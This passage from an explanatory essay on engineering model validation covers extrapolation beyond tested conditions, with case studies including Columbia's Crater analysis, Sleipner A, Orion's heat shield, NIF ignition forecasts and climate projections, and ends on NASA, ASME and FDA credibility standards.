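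The engineer has noticed that the damper gets warm. A heavier mass loses energy to the damper more slowly, so the fluid's temperature should vary less, and so should c. If this is right, a spread calibrated with a light mass will be wider than necessary for a heavy one, which errs on the safe side. With a random c, all the measurements for the mass of 1 are plausible under the model, and so are those for the mass of 2, which were not used to calibrate it. As a further test, Oliver and colleagues calibrated the model again with only the data for the mass of 2. The standard deviation of c fell from about 0.041 to 0.023, as expected. They then predicted the highest speed for the mass of 5, and the true value was well within the predicted distribution.

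The equations of motion are the same in all three cases. They failed in the first but succeeded in the third because the engineer had by then learned something about the cause of the error.

This example is favourable, though, because the heavy mass's highest speed hardly depends on the damper. The hypothesis is about how much c varies, but a cooler damper also has a higher c on average. A rough calculation from the equations behind the simulated data suggests that c falls from 1 to about 0.86 before the mass reaches its highest speed, so it stays above the fitted value of 0.8. Even so, that speed is about 2.62, close to the 2.66 that a constant c of 0.8 would give. The same error in c would have mattered much more if the engineer had needed to know how long the mass takes to come to rest.

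Predictive assessment is meant to find such differences. Engineers calculate how sensitive the quantity of interest is to each parameter, embedded model and error term, and check whether the validation measurements were sensitive to the same ones. If a prediction depends on a parameter that the validation experiments did not test, it is only as reliable as the source of that parameter's value. Oliver and colleagues note that relying on that source is harmless for the speed of light but not for the rate of a poorly understood chemical reaction. Paquette-Rufiange and colleagues object that the assessment is mostly qualitative and comes after the experiments, when it is too late to choose better ones. Their method compares the sensitivities before the experiments are run.

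### Extending the trend of past errors

An engineer can study how a model's error changes across conditions without knowing its source. Roy and Oberkampf (2011), in *A comprehensive framework for verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification in scientific computing*, measure the error under several conditions, fit a line to the results and extend it to the new conditions, with bounds that widen with distance from the data. They consider this more honest than the common practices of ignoring the model's error in new conditions or adjusting parameters to reduce the mismatch with the old data.

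Their example, which uses invented measurements, is a wind tunnel in which air moves at eight times the speed of sound. The air cools as it expands, and below 80 kelvin it can condense and damage the objects under test. A single simulation at the operating pressure of 20 megapascals (MPa) gives 85.3 K, which looks safe. Validation experiments at 7, 10 and 12 MPa give errors of 3.1, 2.89 and 2.8 K, measured by the area metric. The line through these points is

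error = 3.518 − 0.0608 × pressure

At 20 MPa the line gives 2.30 K, with a 95 per cent prediction interval of plus or minus 0.97 K. The same formula gives only 0.41 K at 12 MPa, at the edge of the data. Roy and Oberkampf take the upper end of the interval, 3.27 K, and widen the predicted range on both sides by that amount plus the numerical error. They conclude that there could be up to a 25 per cent chance of the air being too cold, so the operator should heat the air more before it expands.

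The result depends heavily on three points that happen to lie almost on a line. If the middle error had been 2.80 K instead of 2.89 K, the allowance would have nearly doubled, to 6.1 K. The middle error is based on ten measurements that range from 78.5 to 86.4 K, so chance could easily shift it by 0.09 K.

A more basic problem is that the bounds assume the trend continues. In all three validation experiments, the air next to the tunnel walls flows smoothly. At 20 MPa it may be turbulent. Roy and Oberkampf allow for this by treating the effective radius of the tunnel as uncertain, but the error trend comes entirely from experiments with smooth flow. If the model is worse at predicting turbulent flow, the extra error won't appear in those three data points.

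The method is therefore most useful for new input values that are fairly close to the old ones. Roy and Oberkampf say that it doesn't cover outputs other than the one measured, or cases where most of the data come from distantly related systems.

### Small rigs and full-size plants

Engineers who can't test a full-size plant can test a small rig if the same physics governs both. They compare the two using *dimensionless groups*, which are combinations of quantities whose units cancel. For flowing water, the Froude number is speed divided by the square root of the product of gravitational acceleration and length, and it measures the water's momentum relative to the pull of gravity. The Reynolds number is speed times length divided by kinematic viscosity, and it measures momentum relative to internal friction. If all the groups that matter are equal in the rig and the plant, the equations for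 both are identical apart from the units, and a result from one applies to the other after conversion. A plant 25 times as large as the rig is then still within the tested range, as measured by these groups.

A test rig can rarely match all of the plant's dimensionless groups. In a 1/25-scale rig with the same water, equal Froude numbers require a fifth of the plant's speed, but equal Reynolds numbers require 25 times that speed. The *OECD/NEA/CSNI state-of-the-art report on scaling* (Mascari, D'Auria and colleagues, 2023) says that such *scaling distortions* are inevitable in a system as complex as a reactor. Designers match the groups for the most important processes and accept distortions in the others. For example, a rig with the plant's full height but a hundredth of its volume has pipes a tenth as wide, so it has ten times as much wall area per litre of water, and heat stored in the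 metal matters far more than in the plant. However, the most important processes change during an accident, and specialists haven't agreed on how much distortion is acceptable.

Mascari and colleagues also warn that scaling works only while the underlying physics stays the same. They cite emergency reactor cooling, in which water must flow down a ring-shaped gap inside the reactor vessel while steam rushes up it. The steam can sweep the water out through the break in the coolant pipe before it reaches the core. A progress report by the US nuclear regulator, the NRC (1978), compiled nearly all the data from small model vessels, but stated that methods of extrapolating to full scale "remain equivocal".

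Part of the difficulty was choosing between two dimensionless groups. Under the Kutateladze number, the steam speed needed to hold back the water is the same in a vessel of any size. Under the Wallis parameter, that speed increases with the square root of the vessel's size, so it is almost 4 times as high at full scale as at 1/15 scale.

Researchers eventually built a full-scale test vessel. In *Emergency Core Coolant Bypass in a PWR*, Beckjord told the regulator's licensing office in 1990 that, for the conditions of one test, 1/5-scale data extended with the Kutateladze number would have predicted that no water reached the bottom of the vessel. The Wallis parameter would have predicted about 10 per cent of the actual amount. At full scale, most of the water injected near the break was lost, while most of the water injected farther away got through. The NRC says that earlier small-scale tests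 had not shown this uneven flow. The error was on the safe side, since more cooling water arrived than predicted, but the small-scale data couldn't have guaranteed that.

Simulations also had trouble reproducing the uneven flow. In one test, 47 per cent of the water reached the bottom of the vessel, but an older version of the reactor code TRAC predicted 24 per cent. An improved version gave about 47 per cent, although its developers already had the test results. This version reproduced the uneven flow only when engineers divided the vessel into eight sectors instead of four. A model can therefore fail to reproduce a phenomenon that its equations allow for if its grid is too coarse.

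### When the new conditions bring a new mechanism

Checking the range of each embedded model gives some protection against new mechanisms, but only for the variables that engineers think to check. If the new furnace is much taller, for example, the insulation's own weight may compress it at the bottom, where it then conducts heat better. A temperature check would miss this because every temperature would be within the tested range. Oliver and colleagues describe how tests can fail to reveal an influence that an embedded model leaves out. The influence is negligible in simple tests, and the measurements in more complex tests happen not to depend much on that embedded model. They concede that predictive assessment can't detect the omission of a phenomenon that nobody has recognised.

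Doubt about the reliable theory causes the same problem, because the procedure relies on that theory without testing it. Conservation of energy is unlikely to fail in a furnace. The greater danger is that engineers leave out some of the effects the theory should account for. In the spring example, the engineer takes it as certain both that Newton's second law holds and that air resistance is negligible. The second assumption is much weaker and could fail for a larger or faster object. It would be safer to treat air resistance as another embedded model, with its own error term and tests.

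Oliver and colleagues particularly value experiments on the complete system because they can reveal phenomena that nobody anticipated. They are therefore worth doing even if the data are too few or too imprecise for calibration. When engineers cannot test at the final conditions, they can sometimes approach them in stages. In the wind tunnel, for instance, an experiment at 15 MPa might show whether the flow along the walls had become turbulent. The fitted line predicts an error of 2.6 K at that pressure. If the measured error were 5 K, the engineer would have good reason to abandon the line before relying on it at 20 MPa. When a result does come from outside the tested limits, NASA's standard at least requires a warning.

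## How have predictions beyond tested conditions turned out?

Engineers gave a warning of this kind in January 2003, while the space shuttle Columbia was in orbit. About 80 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam had broken off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Despite the warning, NASA's managers concluded that the damage didn't threaten the shuttle's return. On 1 February Columbia broke up during re-entry, killing all seven astronauts.

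### Columbia and the Crater program

Boeing's analysts estimated the damage with a program called Crater, which predicts how deeply debris will penetrate the heat-resistant tiles under the wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board gives its formula in its report of August 2003:

p = 0.0195 × (L/d)^0.45 × d × ρ_P^0.27 × (V − V*)^(2/3) / (S_T^(1/4) × ρ_T^(1/6))

Here p is the depth, L, d and ρ_P are the length, diameter and density of the debris, and V is its speed towards the tile. V* is the speed needed to break the tile's coating, and S_T and ρ_T are the tile's strength and density. The formula began in 1966 as a way to estimate damage from tiny meteoroids, and engineers later adapted it to tiles using tests with small pieces of ice and foam.

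| Quantity | Range covered | Columbia's foam |
|---|---|---|
| Length divided by diameter | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
| Density (pounds per cubic foot) | 1 to 3 | 2.4 |
| Speed (feet per second) | up to 810 | about 700 |
| Diameter (inches) | 0.4 to 2.0 | 6 |
| Volume (cubic inches) | up to 3 | about 1,200 |

Three of the formula's inputs were within range, and one was three times too large. Checking the inputs one at a time would not have shown that the volume, which isn't an input, was 400 times too large. If the shape stays the same, the formula makes the depth proportional to the diameter, so increasing the diameter from 2 inches to 6 triples the predicted depth. No test had shown that tiles behave this way. The tests had also used single tiles, whereas a large piece of foam could hit several at once.

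Crater predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick, which meant that the heat of re-entry could reach the aluminium beneath. The analysts discounted this result because Crater had overestimated the damage in the tests and because it ignored a denser, stronger layer at the bottom of each tile. The first reason is an extrapolation, since a program that overestimates the damage from small debris may not do so for large debris. The second makes physical sense, but it doesn't show how much shallower the damage would be.

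There was also a specific reason to doubt it. On a slide from their briefing, a copy of which is hosted by the University of Edinburgh, the engineers explained that soft foam needs a lot of energy to break a tile's hard coating but can do significant damage once it is through. The coating may therefore have limited the damage in the small tests without offering much protection against a much bigger piece. At the end of the slide, the engineers wrote that the flight condition was "significantly outside of test database" and compared the foam's volume, which they then estimated at 1,920 cubic inches, with the 3 cubic inches used in testing.

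The accident neither confirms nor refutes Crater's prediction about the tiles, because the fatal damage was to the reinforced carbon panels on the leading edge of the wing. The analysts had a similar formula for these panels, calibrated in 1984 with small cylinders of ice. It indicated that debris striking at more than 15 degrees would go through a panel, and one of the team's scenarios had the foam hitting a panel at 21 degrees. The analysts judged that the foam would not penetrate at that angle because it is less dense than ice. According to the board, some engineers were uncomfortable with this, but nobody analyzed the panels further.

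Investigators later examined the same question with physical tests. Spaceflight Now reported that the impact forces in an early test on a fibreglass panel were up to seven times higher than computer analysis had predicted. Warwick reported for FlightGlobal that in July 2003 investigators fired a 0.76-kilogram piece of foam at a real carbon panel at 237 metres per second, and it punched a hole about 40 centimetres square.

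The main fault was in how the analysts used the two formulas. Both gave alarming results outside their domains of validation, and both times the analysts used judgement to make the result less alarming. They knew they needed better evidence and asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers refused. The engineers' briefing stressed the uncertainties. An hour later, the mission's managers heard a spoken summary of the findings without the slides. It covered the uncertainty in one sentence, and the discussion moved on to how long repairs would take after landing.

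### Sleipner A and the missing steel

Sleipner A, a Norwegian gas platform, failed for a different reason. On 23 August 1991, its concrete base was almost completely under water in a fjord for its final pressure tests. Lindberg's *Sleipner A GBS* recounts that people on board heard a loud bang and water began pouring in. The base sank. Nobody was hurt, but NAFEMS (2016) puts the cost at about 700 million dollars.

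The base was a cluster of 24 hollow concrete cells. Where three cells met, they enclosed a small triangular space called a tricell, and the surrounding water pressed on its walls. The designers had calculated the forces in these walls by *finite-element analysis*, which divides a structure into a mesh of small pieces and solves the equations of elasticity approximately on it. SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, found that the calculation had underestimated the shear stresses in the tricell by 47 per cent. (Shear is the tendency of one part of a wall to slide past the next.) The actual stress was therefore almost 1.9 times the calculated value (1/0.53), so a safety factor of 1.5 would not have covered the error.

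Because the calculated load was so low, the designers left out the stirrups, steel bars that tie a wall together through its thickness. Canadian Consulting Engineer's *FAILURE OF AN OFFSHORE PLATFORM* describes later research suggesting that the tricell could have withstood about 20 metres more water if the stirrups had continued higher up the wall, or if another set of bars had been about half a metre longer. Ivar (1997) blames the combination of the inaccurate analysis and the unfortunate arrangement of the steel. The builder tested eight full-scale sections, and the tests confirmed the engineers' explanation, according to the Norwegian Petroleum Museum's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018).

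This was mainly a failure of solution verification. The mesh around the tricells was too coarse to give the shear correctly, although the equations of elasticity were adequate for finding the forces in the walls and the program, NASTRAN, was widely used. A grid convergence study like those described earlier should have revealed the problem, provided the engineers had looked at shear. Stresses usually converge more slowly than displacements, so a mesh can predict accurately how far a wall bends but still predict the forces inside it poorly. NAFEMS has since turned the tricell into an exercise, *NBC Number 06* (2016), in which engineers refine a basic mesh to improve the solution.

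Sleipner is only partly a case of extrapolation. The builder had made concrete platforms since the 1970s, and the physics of this one was familiar. But the survival of the earlier platforms was no evidence about the numerical error in a new calculation, which has to be estimated each time. The pressure test served its purpose as a test of the complete system, because it exposed the mistake before about 200 people would have moved onto the platform.

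### Orion's second flight

As the first section described, Orion's heat shield cracked on Artemis I, and the ground tests had missed the problem because they were hotter than the flight. Engineers had wrongly assumed that a material that survives severe heating will also behave well under milder heating. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (2024), quoted in Spaceflight Now's *NASA confident Artemis 2 heat shield will protect crew during re-entry*, found that material had worn away differently than expected in more than 100 places. Even so, the cabin stayed at a comfortable temperature. Engineers had correctly predicted that the shield would protect the capsule but not how it would wear, and the wear was the better test of whether they understood the shield.

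The subsequent investigation was much more thorough than the one NASA could carry out while Columbia was in orbit. NASA took about 200 samples from the shield and ran 121 heating tests. The best evidence came from a few areas of the flown shield that engineers had identified before the flight as permeable to gas. These areas did not crack, as expected if trapped gas caused the cracking elsewhere. Engineers then heated a test block with permeable and non-permeable sections to check the explanation.

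NASA used this explanation to predict that Artemis II, with the same shield but a different entry path, would lose some charred material, but less than Artemis I did, according to National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test*. Some outside engineers were unconvinced. One told Scientific American that the flight would probably end well, but objected that NASA had neither changed the material nor tested it again without a crew.

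Artemis II returned on 10 April 2026. NASA (2026) reported fewer and smaller areas of char loss on its heat shield than on Artemis I, which was consistent with the ground tests done after the first flight. In October NASA announced that further analysis had confirmed those initial findings. Predictions of the capsule's motion were more precise. Its speed on reaching the atmosphere was within one mile per hour of the predicted speed, and it landed 2.9 miles from its target. One would expect this pattern if the laws of motion are the reliable theory and an embedded model describes the heat shield's behaviour.

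The safe landing alone is weak evidence of who was right beforehand. Suppose a critic had put the chance of a disastrous failure at 20 per cent and a supporter had put it at 1 per cent. The critic then gave a safe return an 80 per cent chance and the supporter 99 per cent, so someone who had found the two equally believable should now favour the supporter by only 55 to 45. The reduced char loss is better evidence, because it follows from NASA's explanation and might easily not have appeared. However, it supports the explanation only for this material on this kind of path. NASA is making more permeable shields for the lunar landing missions, and the flight of the old shield doesn't directly test them.

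### Fusion forecasts at the National Ignition Facility

The National Ignition Facility in California uses lasers to crush a capsule of hydrogen fuel about a millimetre across. Its researchers count a shot as ignition when the fusion reactions release more energy than the lasers delivered. Before 2012, simulations predicted that the capsules would ignite, but the energy released fell far short of ignition.

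No laboratory had ever ignited a capsule, so the designers had no data from the conditions that mattered most. Small imperfections are also very damaging. If the capsule is squeezed unevenly, or some of its shell mixes into the fuel, the fuel loses heat and the reactions die out. A simulation that slightly underestimates these imperfections can therefore predict ignition when the real capsule produces almost nothing. This was a failure of validation, and a finer grid alone would not have added the missing imperfections.

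On 5 December 2022 a shot released 3.15 megajoules from about 2.1 megajoules of laser energy, a gain of 1.5. This time the researchers had a forecast with a stated probability. *Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning* (Spears, Brandon and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, describes the method. They ran many simulations and trained a neural network to imitate them quickly. They then used measurements from earlier shots to estimate how real implosions differed from ideal ones, and applied those estimates to the new design. This gave a distribution of possible energy yields, and the probability of ignition was the share with a gain above 1. Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues call this "data-informed uncertainty" in their 2023 slides, *Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement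 Fusion*.

The sources give different probabilities. Gizmodo's *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success* reports the figure in the Science paper as 74 per cent. Imperial College London's talk announcement, *Predicting fusion ignition*, gives the forecast a week before the shot as around 50 per cent, much higher than for any previous design. The lower figure is safer for judging the method because it is explicitly dated to before the result.

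A single ignition can't show whether the forecast of 74 per cent or the one of 50 per cent was better, because it was only about 1.5 times as likely under the first as under the second. Both did much better than a forecast of 5 per cent would have done. To check whether the method's probabilities are accurate, the researchers would need to compare many forecasts with the results. If they gave 20 different shots a 50 per cent chance each, about ten should ignite.

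The forecast was still an extrapolation, but a much shorter one than those before 2012, and it drew on data from real implosions in the same machine. The forecasters used these data to estimate how wrong the simulations were, and they expressed their uncertainty as a probability. A designer who had done the same before 2012 would have had far fewer relevant shots to learn from, and might have had to report a very wide range.

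### Past projections of global warming

Climate model predictions take decades to check, and some are now old enough to test. A projection can be wrong because the model responds incorrectly to greenhouse gases or because the modellers assumed the wrong emissions. Only the first is an error in the physics, since emissions depend on events such as treaties and recessions, which climate models are not expected to predict.

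Researchers can separate the two errors by using *radiative forcing*, the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other influences, measured in watts per square metre. Suppose modellers assume that forcing will rise by 1.5 watts and their model predicts 0.9°C of warming, but forcing rises by only 1.0 watt and the world warms by 0.6°C. The projection was 50 per cent too high, but both the model and the real climate warmed by 0.6°C per watt, so the model's physics was right.

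The same calculation can show that an accurate prediction was lucky. A second model that assumed 1.5 watts and predicted 0.6°C would match the measured warming exactly, but its response would be only 0.4°C per watt, a third too low. The prediction would be right only because the model's emissions were too high, which offset the error in its physics.

Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 with the warming that followed. Ten were consistent with it, and 14 were consistent when they compared warming relative to forcing. The best-known projection that looked wrong came from James Hansen and colleagues in 1988. Their middle scenario predicted about 50 per cent too much warming, mostly because they had assumed higher levels of methane and chlorofluorocarbons than were later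 observed. Chlorofluorocarbons are refrigerant gases that governments restricted after the projection was published, to protect the ozone layer.

This is good evidence for the models' physics, because the modellers published their predictions before the warming happened and so couldn't have tuned the models to it. The second comparison is made in hindsight, and it could excuse any failure if researchers didn't estimate the real forcing separately from the temperature record. Those estimates are uncertain, which makes agreement easier to achieve, just as a model passes a test more easily when the experiment is poor.

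Whether the emissions error matters depends on the context of use. It doesn't count against the model's response to carbon dioxide, but both errors affect a sea wall built using Hansen's middle scenario. The comparison also covers only global average temperature. A model can get that right and still be wrong about rainfall in one region, just as the turbine models discussed earlier got the total force right but its distribution wrong.

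### Why these cases don't give a failure rate

About half of the predictions above failed, but the failure rate for all predictions beyond tested conditions may be very different, because most of these cases are famous for a dramatic outcome. Suppose engineers make 10,000 such predictions, ten end in disaster, and newspapers cover all ten disasters and two spectacular successes. Readers would see ten failures in twelve cases, or 83 per cent, when the true rate is 0.1 per cent.

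Wrong predictions can also be overlooked, because many never cause an accident. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board examined the shuttle's bolt catchers, which are meant to trap pieces of the bolts that hold the booster rockets to the fuel tank. NASA had never tested the version it was flying and had approved it by extrapolating from 24-year-old tests of a different design. When investigators tested some, every one failed well below the expected load. One failed at 44,000 pounds, although a bolt generates about 46,000 pounds. Its safety factor was therefore 0.96, while the design required 1.4.

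The board thought it unlikely that the bolt catchers had contributed to the accident. Without an accident from another cause, the bad prediction might still have been considered a success. Errors that make a design safer than necessary are even harder to find. If a model overestimates the load on a platform, the owner pays for unnecessary steel and the platform stands for decades, so nobody has a reason to check the prediction.

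Investigators who find a coarse mesh or a neglected warning in a failed project rarely check whether successful projects had the same faults. If half of all successful platforms had equally poor meshes and survived because they had spare strength, a coarse mesh would still be an error, but a much weaker predictor of disaster than the Sleipner case suggests.

More cases would help only if researchers chose them without regard to how they turned out. Even if five randomly chosen predictions all succeeded, the 95 per cent confidence limit on the failure rate would be as high as 45 per cent, because five successes in a row would still have a 5 per cent chance of occurring at that rate. The climate study comes closest to a fair sample because it includes projections that did badly as well as those that did well. But its 17 projections all concern one planet over overlapping decades, so they amount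 to fewer than 17 independent tests, and their success rate doesn't apply to heat shields or concrete. To estimate a rate for those, engineers would need a register of predictions in each field, recorded before the results were known and checked even when nothing went wrong.

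## How do standards turn this evidence into a decision?

While Columbia was in orbit, its managers heard a single sentence about the uncertainty of the damage estimate. The standard NASA wrote after the accident, now NASA-STD-7009B, specifies what engineers must record about a simulation and what they must tell the people who rely on it.

### How critical is the decision?

Thorough checking is expensive, so engineers first assess how much depends on the model. NASA suggests a matrix with two scales, and projects may adapt it. One scale rates the model's influence on the decision, from negligible, when ample test data from the real system are available, to controlling, when the simulation is the only information. The other rates the harm a wrong decision could do, and its top level includes death and the loss of the vehicle.

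| Influence of the model | Negligible harm | Minor | Moderate | Significant | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling | Green | Yellow | Red | Red | Red |
| Significant | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Red | Red |
| Moderate | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow | Red |
| Minor | Green | Green | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| Negligible | Green | Green | Green | Green | Yellow |

If a model falls in a red box, the project should follow the whole standard. In a yellow box, the managers and NASA's technical authority decide how much of it to follow, and in a green box there is no pressing reason to follow it. A wrong judgement about Columbia's wing could kill the crew, so the Crater program would have been in a red box even with only a moderate influence on the decision.

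### Eleven scores

Engineers then score the finished model from 0 to 4 on five factors, and each set of results on six more. A score of 0 always means insufficient evidence. The table summarises what levels 1 and 4 require.

| Factor | Applies to | Level 1 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedigree of the data | Model | Engineers can informally trace some of the data to a source | They can trace all of it to the real system, and it is accurate enough |
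| Verification | Model | Informal checks | Reliable checks of every part and of the links between parts; all errors meet the project's requirements |
| Validation | Model | The concept suits the problem | All outputs match the real system over its full range of operation |
| Use assessment | Results | The type of model is suitable, but the use is new or very different | The use is inside the domain of validation and almost identical to earlier uses |
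| Pedigree of the inputs | Results | As for data | As for data |
| Uncertainty | Results | A description of the sources in words | A statistical analysis that includes all known sources |
| Robustness | Results | Sensitivities guessed from similar problems | Sensitivities known for most inputs and many combinations |
| Technical review | Both, separately | Informal review by colleagues | Independent reviewers reproduce the findings |
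| Management of the work | Both, separately | Informal procedures | The team measures its procedures and improves them |

A model has to meet every condition for a level to receive that score. The validation score depends heavily on what the model's results are compared with. A model scores 2 if its results match a similar system, 3 if they match the real system in a representative environment, and 4 only if they match the real system in its actual operating environment. A reactor code that engineers had tested only on experimental rigs could therefore score no more than 2, however accurate it was.

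A high score does not guarantee a small error either. The project team decides what counts as a match, but at a minimum the uncertainty intervals of the simulation and the measurement must overlap. As in the earlier comparisons with experiments, imprecise measurements therefore make it easier for a model to pass, unless the team sets a stricter criterion in advance.

NASA says engineers should not combine the scores. A model with a 4 on four factors and a 0 for validation would average 3.2, which looks good even though nobody has compared the model with reality.

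### What engineers must report

Decision makers must receive the scores and any gaps between them and the project's thresholds. They must also receive warnings about unmet acceptance criteria, violated assumptions, error messages and unresolved defects, with at least a rough estimate of the effect of each.

Requirement 26 covers extrapolation. Engineers who go beyond a model's permitted uses or its domains of verification and validation must attach a warning to the results, stating which limit they exceeded, by how much, and how this affects the results. For Crater, the first two parts would have been easy to write, because the engineers had already compared the foam's volume with the volume used in testing. The third would have been much harder, because nobody knew the effect, and to complete the warning honestly the engineers would have had to state that.

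Under Requirement 33, engineers can report uncertainty in numbers, describe it in words, or state clearly that neither a number nor a description is available.

A project can therefore comply with the standard even if its model isn't accurate enough. Suppose a model scores 2 for validation because a few of its results match a test rig, and engineers then use it far outside the tested range. If they attach a proper warning and state that they have no estimate of the uncertainty, they can comply even if the answer is wrong by half. The standard requires projects to verify and validate their models, but it sets no minimum scores. It only recommends that they state whether the results are credible enough for the actual use and report the views of engineers who disagree.

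A good argument for this leniency is that some decisions can't wait for better evidence. A shuttle in orbit, for example, has to land eventually. And if the standard required a number for the uncertainty, some engineers would invent one, which is worse than admitting they don't know. But the leniency only works if managers read the warnings and are willing to act on them.

### Model risk in medicine

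ASME's V&V 40, a 2018 standard for medical devices, combines the same two considerations, influence and harm, into a *model risk*, which determines how much evidence a company needs. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) extended this approach in its guidance *Assessing the credibility of computational modeling and simulation in medical device submissions* (November 2023), because companies often hadn't clearly explained why anyone should believe their models. The guidance's recommendations are not legally binding. They cover models built on physical or physiological equations but not those learned from data. NASA (2026), however, has added advice on AI models to the handbook for its own standard.

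FDA scientist Pras Pathmanathan explained the procedure's nine steps in the agency's webinar on the guidance (2024). The company first states the question, the context of use and the model risk. It then chooses the kinds of evidence, sets a level of rigour for each, and explains why the planned evidence would be enough. The FDA recommends discussing this plan with its staff before doing the work. Finally, the company carries out the plan, judges whether the results are adequate and writes a report.

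A model has little influence if the company also relies on animal tests, and a lot if the simulation is the only evidence. Regardless of the model, the harm depends on what would happen to patients if the company answered the question wrongly, and how likely those effects would be.

V&V 40 divides the evidence into factors, which *Recommendations for finite element modelling of nickel-titanium stents* lists under verification, validation and applicability. Applicability covers whether the quantities and conditions in the validation tests are relevant to the actual use. Each factor has a scale of rigour. For the number of physical samples tested, for example, the scale runs from one to several to a statistically meaningful number. A medium model risk normally justifies the middle level, but a company may argue for another.

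V&V 40 implicitly assumes that companies can validate a model on a laboratory bench. Since that is often impractical for models of patients, the FDA's guidance describes eight categories of evidence, including comparisons with animals, individual patients and whole populations.

### A worked example: the simulated patient

Hennigs and colleagues applied the whole procedure to their model of a patient on a ventilator. Their example uses a hypothetical device, software that weans patients off the ventilator by gradually reducing its support. Its developers want to test it on simulated patients to see whether it keeps the volume of each breath, the breathing rate and the carbon dioxide in the exhaled air within safe ranges. Hennigs and colleagues assessed whether the model would be good enough for this trial, but did not run the trial itself.

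They rated the model's influence as medium because the developers would also use bench tests, studies in living subjects and clinical data. They rated the possible harm as low because the software would still have to pass later tests, ventilators have alarms, and doctors monitor patients. Together these ratings give a medium-low model risk.

The low harm rating is open to dispute. The later tests help lower both ratings, so the same safeguard counts twice. If the question is whether the software is safe for patients, a wrong answer could seriously harm them, and a stricter assessor might rate the harm as medium or high.

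Hennigs and colleagues decided in advance that results would count as agreeing if they lay within a 90 per cent confidence interval or had an average error of at most 10 per cent. Where neither criterion applied, they would accept a well-reasoned justification. They then ran nine tests and rated the quality of the evidence from each on several criteria, from 1 (weak) to 4 (very good).

| What they tested | Compared with | Result | Average rating |
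|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen and carbon dioxide in the lungs at different breathing volumes | Published data | Within the 90% interval | 2.00 |
| Oxygen in the blood when some blood bypasses working lung tissue | Published data | Within the 90% interval | 1.90 |
| Response of breathing to carbon dioxide and oxygen in the blood | Published data | Within the 90% interval; average error under 10% | 1.80 |
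| Response to different levels of ventilator support | Published data | Average error under 10% | 1.90 |
| Breaths out of step with the ventilator | Published data | Difference under 5% | 2.00 |
| Lung mechanics in chronic lung disease | Data from ventilated patients | Reported separately | 2.25 |
| Lung volume and exhaled carbon dioxide | Four ventilated patients | See below | 1.58 |
| Plausibility of the equations and their behaviour | Literature and expert opinion | Experts agreed | 3.29 |
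| Realistic behaviour that nobody had programmed in | Literature and expert opinion | Reproduced | 2.67 |

The test with four patients is the most informative because it tests real predictions. For each patient, Hennigs and colleagues calibrated the model on one stretch of data, fixed its parameters and predicted a later stretch. For the patient in their main example, the typical error in lung volume was 42 millilitres, versus 131 without calibration. For the other three it was 21, 81 and 118 millilitres.

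The largest error was for the patient whose ventilator setting changed during the prediction. Four patients are too few to show whether the change caused the error, and the setting was not the one the weaning software adjusts. But the software's purpose is to change the ventilator's support, so predictions after a change matter more than those during steady treatment.

The average over all nine tests is 2.15. The highest rating is for plausibility, which rests partly on expert opinion, and the lowest is for the comparison with the four patients. The average hides this difference, which illustrates why NASA advises against combining scores. Hennigs and colleagues regard the numbers as a supplement to their overall judgement.

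They had not finished verifying the program either. They had checked units and conservation laws, but had not fully tested whether the results converge with smaller time steps. They describe their validation results as conditional on the program being correct, and say that verification must be complete before any regulatory submission.

Even so, Hennigs and colleagues judged the model fit for medium-low-risk trials before any tests on patients. That is reasonable if other tests come between the simulation and the first patient, and if verification finds no serious mistakes. The same evidence would not be enough if the simulation were the only safeguard. Hennigs and colleagues say that higher-risk uses would need more patients and independent validation.

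The last step of such an assessment is an argument. Brent Craven of the FDA said in the webinar that V&V 40 doesn't prescribe how to calculate a final credibility value, and that the outcome is "often a justification" and "somewhat subjective sometimes". Another official said that a company could in theory seek approval for a device in the highest risk class with simulations alone, but that this would be quite challenging in practice.

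### Maturity and margins

William Oberkampf, Martin Pilch and Timothy Trucano developed an earlier scoring system, the Predictive Capability Maturity Model (2007), at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs parts of US nuclear weapons. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (Barbedienne, Lanugue and colleagues, 2026) lists its six dimensions, each with several levels of maturity: geometric fidelity, physics and material fidelity, code verification, solution verification, validation, and uncertainty and sensitivity analysis. Unlike NASA's factors, these include geometric detail and leave out how well the team manages its work. Barbedienne and colleagues think the system is a quick way to find a model's weak points but mainly suits three-dimensional models.

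A maturity score rates the quality of the evidence but doesn't establish whether the design is safe. To judge that, the US nuclear weapons laboratories use a method called *quantification of margins and uncertainties*. The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992, so the laboratories have to assess ageing or modified weapons from calculations, smaller experiments and the records of old tests. The margin M is the distance between the best estimate of some quantity and the threshold at which the weapon would no longer work, and U is the uncertainty in that distance. If M/U is well above 1, the weapon should work even if the estimate is wrong by as much as U.

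For the reactor in the first section, the margin M is 90 degrees. If the uncertainty U in the calculated temperature is 60 degrees, M/U is 1.5. The reactor's legal limit is fixed, but a weapon's threshold is itself an estimate. If the reactor's limit were uncertain by 80 degrees, and the two errors were independent, U would be √(60² + 80²) = 100 degrees. M/U would fall to 0.9, and the margin would no longer cover the uncertainty.

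The ratio bears directly on the decision, but it is only as reliable as U, which leaves out any mechanism nobody has thought of. A ratio of 1.5 is much more reassuring if U comes from many relevant tests than if it comes from one engineer's guess. Decision makers therefore need to know both the ratio and the quality of the evidence behind it.

### Are the scores worth having?

Barna Szabó, of the engineering software company ESRD, argues that compliance with the ASME and NASA standards creates an "illusion of trustworthiness". The standards require evidence that engineers carried out suitable procedures, whereas a decision maker needs to know how large the error in the quantity of interest could be. In one of Szabó's examples, engineers are asked to report all of a spacecraft's safety margins to within 3 per cent. NASA's charts of scores from 0 to 4 can't show whether they have achieved this.

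This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats compliance as proof of accuracy, but the standards do allow a project to set a numerical limit. NASA requires projects to record acceptance criteria for verification, validation and uncertainty, and a 3 per cent limit could be one of them.

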